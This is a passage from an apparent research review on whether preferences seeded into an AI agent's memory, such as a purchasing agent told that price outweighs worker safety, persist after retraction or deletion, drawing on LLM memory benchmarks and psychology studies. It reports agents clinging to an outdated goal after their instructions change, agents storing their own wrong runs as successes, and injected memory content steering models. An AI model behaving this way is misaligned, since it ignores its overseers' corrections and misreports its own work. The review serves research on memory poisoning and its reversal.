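These rates can overstate how often the models erred in a single run, because a case counted as a failure if the model got it wrong in any of several repeated runs. With five runs, for example, a model with an independent 17% chance of error in each would fail about 60% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B also failed 99% of the cases in which the right list stayed the same, so its 98% failure rate reflects general trouble with the task more than trouble with corrections. The comparison is more informative for Qwen3.5-9B, which failed 47% and 43% of the unchanged cases in the two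 tasks. Corrections seem to have raised its failure rate by some 13 to 20 points, though the two kinds of case differ in other ways.

Some of the failures did come from the withdrawn evidence. When Xu and colleagues asked the models to rank all the candidates, candidates that a correction had restored often stayed near the bottom, as if the withdrawn evidence still excluded them. Sometimes the model ranked a restored candidate first but still left it off the list. Failures also became more common as the gap between the flawed evidence and its correction grew, so a correction may work less well when an agent learns only after ten sessions that an entry was false.

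The training results suggest that models can learn to reduce the problem, since training on rules also helped with circuits. But training is awkward to use in a reversal experiment because it changes the agent, so the baseline and seeded copies would need the same training. A company also can't usually retrain the model behind its purchasing agent.

A model may also accept a correction without weighing it. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) examined 115 cases in which language models, among them the small Qwen 3.5 4B, had adopted a false claim. A true correction with no supporting evidence restored the right answer in 108 cases. When the correction was false but appeared beside verified true evidence, the models gave the right answer in only 24 cases. In a separate set of 115 cases where the model was initially right, it was still right in 22 after receiving a false correction with true evidence.

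So the 108 successes probably owe more to compliance than to judgement about what was true. Compliance could be enough for an experimenter who only wants to undo a seed. But a model that follows any text labelled as a correction can abandon the retraction as easily as it accepted it, for example when it reads one of its own old notes asserting that price comes first.

All of these experiments concern facts. In them, an explicit retraction usually corrects the model's direct answer to a simple question but often fails to correct the conclusions that follow from it. None shows a full return to baseline.

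### When a newer entry contradicts the old one

Users seldom declare their old preferences invalid. They may mention, for example, that they have lost interest in thrillers, and an assistant has to infer that the earlier entry no longer holds. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark of simulated conversations in which ten users add, change and withdraw preferences, activities and goals over a week, a month or a quarter. In the longest version, each user has about 2,000 sessions. Updates make up 18% of the memory operations and deletions make up 19%.

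Memora scores each answer on two lists of requirements. One names the current information that the answer should include, and the other names the outdated information that it should leave out. Let MPA be the share of the first list that the answer satisfies and FAA the share of the second. The score is

$$\mathrm{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\; \mathrm{MPA} - \lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{FAA})\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

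where the two $N$s are the lengths of the lists. The penalty is fairly gentle. With three items to include and two to leave out, $\lambda$ is 0.4, so an answer that contains all three current items and both outdated ones still scores 0.6. The score alone cannot reveal how much a system relies on old memories, and the size of the penalty is more useful.

For six memory systems, all using GPT-4o-mini to write the answers, the average penalty rose from 18.2 points with a week of conversations to 29.5 with a quarter, on a scale where the three types of task add up to 300. Their scores before the penalty also fell, so the penalty grew from about 12% of the score to 29%. By contrast, the penalty fell for language models that read the conversations directly. Without extended reasoning, their average penalty dropped from 32.6 points to 17.8, because the longer histories no longer fit into the context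 and the outdated preferences were cut along with other text.

Uddin and colleagues also examined 25 bad recommendations by the best memory system and attributed 16 of them to outdated memories. For example, the system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. A reading preference is closer to a value than a meeting date is, but as in the experiment by Dabas and colleagues, the preference was the user's and not the agent's. Memora also lacks a comparison group of users who never held the old preference, so some of the suggestions attributed to outdated memories might have appeared anyway.

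Knowledge from training can distort tests of contradiction in the other direction. *CMI-Mem* (2026) discusses this problem in MemoryAgentBench, which tests whether a system suppresses information that a user has invalidated. Some of the benchmark's expected answers are deliberately false, so a strong model may ignore a stored entry that conflicts with its training. A model could also ignore a seeded value for this reason, which is another reason to confirm the shift before adding the contradicting entry.

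One older experiment, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023), did measure attitudes. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca short texts on 20 debate topics, such as whether esports belong in the Olympics, then asked five polling questions about each topic and scored the answers from −2 to 2. A text arguing for one side moved all three models towards that side. When the prompt contained texts for both sides, the average answers were statistically indistinguishable from those given with no text, whichever side came first.

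The experiment cannot distinguish a return to baseline from a move to the middle of the scale, because the models were already close to neutral without any text. In the invented scores used earlier, the purchasing agent gives worker safety 7 out of 10 at baseline and 3 with the seed in place. With two opposing entries in memory, the score might return to 7, or it might reach only 5 because the model treats the matter as disputed, which would be a residual ratio of 0.5. The two texts in the experiment were also alike in length and style, whereas a seeded entry and a later opposing one may differ in wording, detail and the number of notes that repeat them. An average near zero can also hide positive scores on some topics and negative scores on others.

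The same study suggests that discrediting the source of a seeded value is a better way to retract it than declaring it false. When Bian and colleagues attributed the opinion to "your enemy", it had less effect on ChatGPT and Vicuna, though it still had some. An experimenter can truthfully tell the agent that an outsider wrote the seeded entry, which undermines the agent's reason for trusting the preference. In the study, however, the models received the label together with the opinion, before they had acted on it.

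### When the model is told to disregard the entry

An instruction to disregard a memory means that the model should behave as if the text were absent, as it is in the baseline condition. The instruction leaves open whether the memory was true. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is weaker because it means only that the model should not bring the memory up.

Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, introduced ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 multi-turn conversations that measures what they call in-context forgetting. A model does this when it sets aside interfering information in its context and keeps the useful part, with no change to its weights. Advanced models did well when there was no interfering information and struggled considerably when there was. Models with better memory were not correspondingly better at forgetting, so a company could not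 count on a model with stronger recall to disregard a retracted memory more reliably. The effect of longer contexts varied with the scenario.

A model may still use information internally even when it withholds it. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to withhold particular knowledge when the prompt called for it. The models did so in up to 95% of cases while keeping 80% of unrelated knowledge. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional answer at each one. In the trained models, the correct answer appeared in the middle layers and remained until the last layer, where the refusal replaced it.

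Suppression at the last layer may be enough to protect a secret, provided that nobody finds a question that gets around it, but it could fail completely for a value. A model that has learned to withhold a sentence has not learned to choose a factory as if it had never read that sentence, and the order form has no field where the withheld words would appear. The evidence on instructed disregard supports suppression of the direct answer but does not yet show whether values return to baseline. A later section describes an audit that applies six kinds of probe to instructed forgetting.

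### When a model withdraws its own answer

Some research uses "retraction" to mean that a model takes back something it has just written, without anyone supplying a notice. This matters for seeded memories because an agent that has accepted a retraction notice must still take back its own earlier conclusions, such as the supplier policy.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", placed one of the model's own wrong answers in its reply, and let it continue writing. They kept only wrong answers that the same model contradicted when asked separately, for instance about where the person was born, so the models had the knowledge needed to catch each error.

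The three models seldom withdrew their wrong answers. Llama3.1-8B withdrew 26% of its wrong answers on questions drawn from Wikidata and 15% on questions about the children of celebrities. The other two models withdrew between 1.5% and 13% of theirs. Of the answers that were withdrawn, 77 to 99% were wrong, depending on the model and the questions.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on unrelated questions. When applied to the models' own mistakes, the probe was poor at detecting the errors but good at predicting whether the model would withdraw its answer. They interpret the probe's output as the model's belief at that moment, which can differ from the answer the model gives when asked separately.

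They then pushed the activations directly towards "this answer is incorrect" at the last word of the answer, which raised the withdrawal rate above 70% in all three models. Pushing the other way cut it to nearly zero. Part of the effect came from extra writing after the answer. Llama3.1-8B normally stopped straight after its answer on 74% of the Wikidata questions. After the push towards "incorrect", it did so on only 0.2%, and it went on to write details such as a birthplace, which can expose the error. The 70% covers correct answers as well as wrong ones, so the intervention made the models more likely to withdraw answers in general, but no better at selecting which to withdraw.

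This suggests that having the right information in its context is not enough for the purchasing agent. If the model treats "Certificate optional" as settled policy, it may never connect the policy to the retracted entry. Prompting the model to check where the policy came from, and whether its source still stands, might help it make that connection. But the experiment may not apply here, because it tested factual answers that a model had written moments earlier, while the agent reads a policy from six sessions ago as a retrieved document.

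### Answering a question and placing an order

After a retraction, the experimenter asks the purchasing agent whether it has learned that price matters more than worker safety. It replies that the memory was false. The next morning, the agent receives four bids and an order form to fill out and return, and it again orders from the cheapest factory.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's stated belief, which is its answer to a question, from its behaviour, which is the action it selects through a tool call. A test that used only the question would give a residual ratio near 0, but the ratio for the orders might still be 0.6.

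The wording of the task could produce such a gap. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 300 false claims that models usually correct when shown them alone. They then embedded each claim in an ordinary work request with some background, a required output format and an instruction to avoid extra commentary. Models failed to correct between 19% and 90% of the claims they had corrected in isolation, depending on the model.

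| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The benchmark used up to ten versions of the request for each claim, and the median number of attempts before a model complied was between one and four. The rates therefore seem to reflect whether at least one ordinary wording suppresses the correction, and a single request would probably suppress it less often. The instruction to avoid commentary also gave the models a reason to omit the correction. Purchasing software imposes similar constraints, however, because an order form has no place for remarks about a withdrawn memory.

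Chen and colleagues looked for internal signs that Qwen3.5-9B had missed the errors, using 134 false claims that it corrected when they were presented alone but not when they appeared in a task. The model's internal representation of the claim was nearly identical in both settings, and its uncertainty at those words was closely correlated between them ($r = 0.96$). In the early layers, attention to the claim was only about 0.6 times as high when there was a task. They conclude that the model detects the error but fails to act on it. The similar representations are weak evidence for this, because the same words may well produce similar representations in any two settings. The conclusion is better supported by an intervention on the activations that raised the correction rate from 0 to 58.2% without changing the weights, which suggests that the model still had much of its ability to correct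 the claims.

The false claims in that experiment conflicted with knowledge from training. A retracted memory conflicts with a notice in the context, which might be easier to overlook or, because it is in the text the agent is reading, harder. To test this with the purchasing agent, the experimenter gives copies of it the same bids in a bare order request, in a request that adds "check whether any memory you rely on has been withdrawn", and in an open question about which factory is best. All the copies read the seeded entry and the notice, but the experimenter removes the supplier policy from half of them. If the reminder returns the orders to baseline, the agent could apply the retraction, but the task had kept it from doing so. If only removing the policy helps, the preference persisted because of that policy, which the agent wrote itself. If the agent still orders from the cheapest factory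 with the reminder present and the policy removed, the seeded sentence is probably still influencing its choice despite the notice, and the next step is to delete that sentence.

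## Whether preferences and attitudes outlast factual beliefs

A false fact can conflict with what a language model learned in training. If a memory places the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, the model may reject it without any correction from the experimenter, because many of its training texts place the tower in Paris. Nothing in the training data shows a preference such as "always recommend Python" to be false. If seeded memories lose their influence by conflicting with training data, seeded values should fade more slowly than seeded facts and respond less to correction.

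But facts and values don't divide neatly by whether they conflict with training. The model learned nothing in training that could contradict the fact "Factory C failed its audit in March", while the value "Price matters more than worker safety" goes against much of what developers train models to express. The audit result could therefore outlast the preference for low prices.

### Injected preferences over twenty turns

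The most direct comparison in language models comes from Wang, who injected ten pieces of content: four false facts, two preferences, two instructions (such as sharing user information freely) and two personas (such as a pirate). Across 20 models with 1.5 billion to a trillion parameters, 20% to 100% of each model's replies reflected the injected content. These rates measure how readily the models took up the content, but not how long it lasted.

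Wang tested how long the injected behavior lasted in only four models, using a ten-turn test on Llama-3.1-8B and a twenty-turn test on the other three. After the injection, Wang sent unrelated messages and at intervals asked a new question that could bring out the behavior. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, that showed the behavior at the start and after twenty turns.

| Injected content | Qwen2.5-coder-3B | Qwen2.5-coder-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
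|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 |
| False fact | 0, then 5 | 0, then 5 | 0, then 0 |
| Persona | 5, then 0 | 5, then 0 | 3, then 5 |
| Instruction | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 5 |

Only the preferences lasted on all four models. An earlier abstract by Wang claimed more broadly that preferences, personas and instructions all persist at 100% over ten turns, while models correct facts that conflict with their training. The final paper drops the claim about personas, which mostly faded on Llama, and the general claim about facts. The samples are small, so even when all five runs agree, the true rate could be as low as 57%.

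These results don't show that preferences persist after the injected text is removed, because Wang describes no step that removes it. The text apparently stayed in the conversation throughout. Wang's explanation, that models keep following what is in their context because they learn in training to stay consistent with it, also assumes the text was still there. In terms of the residual ratio, Wang measures the seeded score $S$ at several times but never the score after removal, $R$. Removing the injected text and every reply it influenced would restore the baseline input, and therefore the baseline behavior, for preferences as well as facts.

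A separate test in the paper did include a removal. Average drift was 0.101 with no intervention and 0.067 after a reset to the clean starting state, so about two thirds of the drift remained. Since the weights were fixed, either the reset missed something or the measure also counted ordinary variation between runs. Each method had only nine trials, and Wang doesn't report drift separately for facts and preferences.

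The baseline for the preferences is uncertain too, because a model may recommend Python without being told to. In another of Wang's tests, Llama's replies never counted as contaminated when nothing had been injected, which is evidence against an unprompted preference at the start of a conversation, though one could still develop later. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that after hours of debugging, a model that at first says it has no preferences may begin to assert them, such as a preference for Python. A matching twenty-turn run with no injection would show how much of the result was due to the injected text.

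The preferences in Wang's paper are also closer to instructions than to values. A model can obey "always recommend Python" or "use formal language in all responses" without weighing anything differently. The purchasing agent's seeded memory contains no instruction, so the agent has to work out what the memory implies for each set of bids.

### Liking that survives a corrected meaning

Psychologists have tested more directly whether a preference survives the loss of its factual basis. In *Affective Perseverance* (Sherman and Kim, 2002), 19 Stanford students who knew no Chinese learned supposed English meanings for 20 Chinese characters. Half of the meanings were pleasant, such as "peace", and half were unpleasant, such as "disease". The students then chose the character they preferred from pairs that each contained one with a pleasant meaning and one with an unpleasant meaning. Afterward,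 they read on a computer that the meanings were wrong, learned neutral ones, such as "calendar", and chose again.

The students preferred the character with the pleasant meaning 73.7% of the time before the correction and 59.6% after it. Sherman and Kim swapped the meanings between two versions of the experiment, so a group with no preference based on meaning should score 50%. This gives

$$\rho = \frac{59.6 - 50}{73.7 - 50} \approx 0.41$$

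Forgetting the new meanings doesn't explain the result. In pairs where students could recall both neutral meanings, they preferred the character with the formerly pleasant meaning 63.3% of the time, at least as often as in the whole set. A wish to appear consistent doesn't explain it either, because 22 other students who made no choices before the correction still preferred the characters with formerly pleasant meanings 57.5% of the time.

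The students might also have doubted the correction, since the neutral meanings were as invented as the first set. Sherman and Kim therefore ran a third study with real characters and their true meanings, and gave 19 students a published guide to Chinese to check them in. The preference fell from 70.0% to 59.5%, so about half of the shift in liking remained (a ratio of 0.48), even though most of the students' beliefs had changed. When they later chose the word closest to what each character meant, they picked a synonym of the true meaning 84.2% of the time.

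The two figures are not comparable, so they don't show that the liking was about three times as persistent as the belief. The students took the synonym test only once, after the correction, so there is no seeded score to divide by. They had also learned the false meanings poorly, recalling only 46.3% of them. The ratios for liking are rough as well, with standard errors of about 0.15 and 0.22 if the scores before and after are treated as independent.

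In a fourth study, giving a character a new meaning with the opposite emotional tone changed the preference, whereas a neutral meaning had not. For a seeded value, the nearest equivalent is an entry that contradicts the old one, such as "worker safety matters more than price", rather than a notice that the old entry was wrong. However, the new meaning may have created a new preference that outweighed the old one without removing it, and a contradicting entry could do the same.

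Sherman and Kim suggest that feelings persist because people experience them as valid in a way that facts are not. A language model with fixed weights carries no feeling from one session to the next, but an agent can separate a preference from its basis by writing down only the preference. After reading that Factory C failed an audit, the agent might note "avoid Factory C" without the reason. If the audit entry were later removed, the note would remain and would contain no fact to check. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* that agents with long-term memory can store a claim accepted from a user as a preference, a background fact or a workflow, and reuse it later.

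### Attitudes towards politicians

Attitudes towards politicians are closer to the values at issue here than liking for unfamiliar characters is. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) reports three experiments in which negative political information kept shaping attitudes after it was effectively discredited, even when the correction came immediately. In one of the designs, people read a false claim that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon, and even after a correction they rated the candidate lower than a control group did.

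*Belief Echoes* (2013), the dissertation behind this work, distinguishes two ways a claim can keep affecting attitudes after it is corrected. In an affective echo, the claim affects a person's evaluation more strongly than the correction does, largely without the person's awareness. In a cognitive echo, the person accepts that the claim is false but reasons that a candidate who attracts such claims has probably done something else wrong. A different factual belief then supports the attitude, so its survival is not evidence that attitudes resist correction more than beliefs do. A purchasing agent could similarly accept that a factory's failed audit was an error but infer that the factory probably has other problems.

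Political loyalty seems to matter, although accounts differ on how much. The dissertation reports affective echoes across party lines, with cognitive echoes more likely when the claim fits a person's existing views. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) report that the effect of the felon's donations appeared only when the candidate belonged to the opposing party.

Withdrawing praise can push opinion in the opposite direction. In three experiments by Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013), discrediting positive information about political figures produced a "punishment effect", which does not fit belief perseverance. If a person rates a politician lower than someone who never heard the praise, the residual ratio is negative. An experimenter who retracts a seeded value should therefore check whether the agent has shifted past its baseline in the opposite direction, as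 well as whether some of the original shift remains.

### False answers and implanted memories

A seeded value looks to the agent like its own view, and one study put people in a similar position. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people for their opinions on political issues, secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side, and then showed people the altered answers as their own. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people, participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for the answers, much as writing an explanation strengthened the beliefs about firefighters.

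The experiment measured how long the shift lasted but didn't test whether it survived a correction, so it has the same limit as Wang's. But it suggests a risk for the purchasing agent. An agent that has to justify each order may write arguments for the seeded preference into its own notes.

People can also give up implanted memories. In *Rich False Memories of Autobiographical Events Can Be Reversed* (2021), Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues suggested invented childhood events to participants over three interviews. False memories developed in 27% of cases with mild suggestion and 56% with heavy suggestion. The interviewers then explained that memories can come from outside sources, such as family stories, and that repeated interviews can create false ones. The rates fell to about 15% and 25%, their levels at the first interview.

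Whether this counts as a full return depends on the baseline. The residual ratio is close to 0 if the baseline is the first interview. But the suggestion had already begun by then, and someone who had never heard of the invented event would presumably have no memory of it. With a baseline of 0, the ratios are $15/27 \approx 0.56$ and $25/56 \approx 0.45$. A year later, after a full debriefing, the rate was 5%. These figures measure beliefs about the past, so the study doesn't show whether a preference based on an implanted experience would disappear along with the memory.

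### Impressions of a man called John

The strongest evidence against persistent attitudes comes from three experiments by Mickelberg and colleagues, each with about 300 people. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them neutral. One group read a claim that he had done something seriously wrong, a second group read the same claim and later a retraction, and a control group read a neutral statement instead of the claim. Everyone then rated how likeable John was and answered seven questions that measured how much they relied on the claim.

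The experiments had all three groups and both measures, so they allow a comparison that the studies of Chinese characters and politicians do not. The residual ratios below are calculated from the reported differences between groups, with approximate standard errors in brackets.

| False claim about John | Ratio for liking | Ratio for reliance on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| He had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.20 (0.14) | 0.06 (0.03) |
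| He kicked his dog in the head | 0.21 (0.06) | 0.12 (0.03) |
| He cut down his neighbors' tree | −0.12 (0.17) | 0.01 (0.03) |

Only the claim about the dog had a statistically detectable effect on both measures after its retraction. When Mickelberg and colleagues pooled the three experiments, the remaining effect on liking was −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.09) and the effect on reliance was 0.25 (−0.02 to 0.52). Both results remained inconclusive when they added their earlier experiments, in which people rated John repeatedly while reading.

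The two experiments that found no effect do not prove that liking fully returned to baseline. Mickelberg and colleagues also tested whether any remaining effect in those experiments was small enough to ignore, and the results were inconclusive. They suggest that the true effect may be very small, which would explain why studies of this size detect it only sometimes. Even so, the ratios for liking are all well below the 0.4 to 0.8 that the firefighter experiments found for beliefs. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that attitudes outlast factual beliefs.

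Liking kept a larger share of its shift than reliance in the first two experiments, but a smaller share in the third. The errors for liking are also two to five times as large as those for reliance, because the claims moved the likeability ratings far less, relative to the spread between people, than they moved the answers to the seven questions. The reliance measure isn't purely factual, since it includes statements such as "John should be ashamed of his behaviour". A modest difference between attitudes and beliefs could exist without showing up clearly in these data.

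Some retracted claims about people seem to last. Mickelberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression kept affecting how people judged a patient. In another study, people fully discounted a retracted claim that a student had slapped his girlfriend. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the diagnosis was harder to dislodge because it fit existing prejudices, while the claim about the slap fit nothing people already believed about the student. To test this, they added a supporting detail to every claim about John, such as a visit to the vet for the dog's head injury, but only the claim about the dog persisted.

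### Resistance, hidden notes or loose measurement

A seeded value could seem to outlast a seeded fact for three reasons. The value may be harder to correct, so the model keeps more of the shift even after reading the same kind of notice. It may be harder to locate, because it has spread into notes that don't repeat its wording. Or researchers may measure values more loosely than facts, and mistake noise, a poor baseline or a lenient judge for persistence.

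In one of Wang's defences, a fresh copy of the model that had not seen the injected content checked the replies. This reduced contamination by a median of 36.5% across eight models. It worked better on facts than on preferences, because the copy could compare a fact with what it already knew. External validation, which Wang describes as having access to reference outputs, reduced contamination by a median of 100%. An injected preference is much easier to detect once the agent's baseline choices are on record.

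An experimenter could separate the three explanations by seeding some purchasing agents with a false fact ("Factory C passed every safety inspection this year") and others with a value ("price matters more than worker safety"). Both seeds should increase orders from Factory C, which is cheap and has no certificate. The experimenter would adjust the wording until both produce the same increase, say 30 percentage points, and then compare the residual ratios under different kinds of removal.

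| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Values resist correction | In a single session with no derived notes, the same notice leaves a larger ratio for the value than for the fact |
| Values are harder to locate | After ten sessions, a search for related notes leaves a larger ratio for the value, but deleting everything written with the seed in view brings both ratios to about zero |
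| Researchers measure values more loosely | The value has a larger ratio when a judge rates the agent's explanations, but the ratios are equal when the experimenter counts orders |

The notice has to suit both seeds, or its wording alone might cause a difference between the ratios. "An outsider wrote this entry, and it does not come from your experience" is true of both. The ten-session test should also use recorded supplier emails to exclude the effects of the agents' earlier orders.

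More than one explanation could be right. For example, the value might have a ratio of 0.3 after the notice in a single session and 0.5 after the search at the end of ten sessions, while the fact has a ratio of 0.1 in both tests (all figures are invented). The value would then be both harder to correct and harder to locate than the fact.

The experimenter should then repeat the single-session test with two more seeds, a fact that conflicts with training and a value that doesn't, such as a preference for suppliers that deliver on Tuesdays. If the two seeds that conflict with training fade and the other two persist, then persistence depends on whether a seed conflicts with training, not on whether it is a fact or a value. In that case, the preferences in Wang's experiments would have lasted because they didn't conflict with the models' training, and a seeded preference for price over safety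 might be easier to reverse than a false inspection record.

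## Effects carried forward by the agent's actions and by other agents

Deleting the seeded memory and every note written from it does not undo the purchasing agent's orders. Suppose that over ten weeks the agent let the certified factories' contracts lapse and signed contracts with cheaper, uncertified ones, so that only uncertified factories remain on the company's supplier list. When the agent compares bids from that list in week eleven, it has to order from an uncertified factory, and so would an agent that had never had the seeded memory.

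Traces of past actions can work as a memory outside the store. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), simulated agents learning to navigate left traces of their earlier interactions in the environment and could read them later, without any explicit objective to do so. The company's records are traces of this kind, and they can affect the next order. The supplier list limits the agent's options. Three punctual deliveries support a belief about the world, that Factory C is reliable. A language model may also simply continue the pattern of ordering from Factory C, which will make the agent look as if it still prefers low prices.

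### A changed situation or a changed value

The experimenter can separate the effects of memory and environment by swapping them between runs. At the end of week ten, they save the seeded agent's memory, with only the seed deleted, and the company's supplier list, contracts and order history. They save the same things from the twin run, then test all four combinations of memory and environment on the same purchasing tasks. The invented scores below are the average safety rating, from 0 to 10, of the factories the agent chooses.

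| Memory | Twin's environment | Seeded run's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Twin's memory | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Seeded run's notes, seed deleted | 6.4 | 4.3 |

Write $Y(m,e)$ for the score with memory $m$ and environment $e$, where 0 stands for the twin's version and 1 for the seeded run's. The total shortfall is then

$$\underbrace{Y(0,0)-Y(1,1)}_{2.7} \;=\; \underbrace{Y(0,0)-Y(0,1)}_{\text{situation: } 1.8} \;+\; \underbrace{Y(0,0)-Y(1,0)}_{\text{notes: } 0.6} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{interaction}}_{0.3}$$

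Two thirds of the shortfall comes from the altered records, which lower the score even for an agent with a clean memory. The notes account for another 0.6. The last 0.3 appears only when the notes and the altered records occur together. For example, a note praising Factory C might matter only where Factory C is bidding. If the agent with its accumulated notes had scored 7.0 in the twin's environment, repairing the supplier list would help the company more than continuing to search the agent's memory.

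Orders placed in the altered environment may provide no information about the agent's values. If every factory on the list lacks a certificate, the safety difference $\Delta s$ between any two bids is close to zero, so the experimenter cannot estimate the weight $\beta_s$ that the agent gives to safety, however many choices it makes. The experimenter has to add bids from new suppliers that do differ in safety. If the agent's weights on those bids match the twin's, it has its baseline values, even if its everyday orders are still much worse.

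The order history is harder to classify because it is part of the company's records, but the model reads it as text, just as it reads a memory. Giving the agent the altered supplier list with the twin's order history would show how much of the effect comes from having fewer options and how much from reading about its own past orders. Some actions can't be undone in any version of the test. The company has already paid for the shirts and strained its relations with the certified factories. Side effects like these also limit the replay methods covered later.

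### Past tasks as examples to copy

Many agents store completed tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for the next task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied three such agents: one that writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on networks of devices. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output also tended to resemble the stored output, which the paper calls *experience-following*.

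Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the driving agent's starting records. The agent's performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks, although it stored nothing new.

If the agent also stores its own output, it can repeat its mistakes in later tasks. The figures below, from the study's 2025 preprint, show each agent's success rate under different rules for adding and deleting records. The agents used GPT-4o-mini and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

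| Records in memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting records only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks approved by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Tasks checked against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

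The deletion rule in the table judges a record by what happened when the agent used it. Once the agent has retrieved record $i$ often enough (about five times), the system deletes the record if

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{m=1}^{n_i}\Phi_m \le \beta$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tasks for which the agent retrieved it, $\Phi_m$ is the score on the $m$-th of those tasks, and $\beta$ is a threshold. When the scores came from the right answers, deletion improved all three agents, by 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points. When they came from a language model's judgement, deletion cost the driving agent 3 points and the network agent 7.6. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the judge's errors, which sometimes led it to remove useful examples.

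These experiments measured accuracy, and the rule deleted records for poor results, regardless of where the records came from. The same rule could entrench the seeded value in the purchasing agent. If the company scores orders by price and punctuality, the orders from Factory C will score well and remain as examples, while the system may delete an expensive order from a certified factory. Values have no right answers to check against, but in a reversal experiment the twin's choices could serve as the standard.

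The problem is worse when an agent grades its own work. *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* describes systems in which the same agent carries out a task, summarises the outcome and decides what to store. A wrong but self-consistent run can then be stored as a success. For example, the purchasing agent could file an order under "lowest bid secured" and later retrieve it as a model of good buying.

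*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) comes closest to showing a change in values. It reports that experience gathered only from harmless tasks made agents less safe in high-risk situations. The paper suggests this happens because such experience consists of completed tasks, which strengthens the agents' tendency to act instead of refusing. Records of refusals reduced the problem but made the agents refuse too often. Ten weeks of completed orders might therefore make any purchasing agent more willing to place the next one. The unseeded twin would show the same shift, so the shift doesn't count as residue from the seeded memories.

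### Goals that continue through a record of past actions

A purchasing agent's log may still show ten weeks of buying on price after the reason for doing so is gone. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, created a similar situation in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent to minimise its portfolio's carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to return to low-emission stocks and sell the others. By then, its transcript was full of profitable trades, and it held many of the stocks it was supposed to sell.

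Two scores kept buying and holding apart. Let $\phi$ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its main goal, and $\psi$ the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that it should have sold. With $e$ for the run being tested and $b$ for a baseline run that had no profit phase,

$$\mathrm{GD}_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad \mathrm{GD}_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

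Across models and conditions, drift through inaction was larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost exactly as it should have, but the longer the profit phase lasted, the more of the old stocks it failed to sell. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 trading quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 quarters.

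To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They conclude that models partly copy the pattern of their own past output, but call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

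The description of the temporary goal stayed in the prompt throughout, so the experiment was more like a retraction than a deletion. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, came closer to deletion with a test they call goal reversal. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The old goal remained only in what the agent had said and done. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched too.

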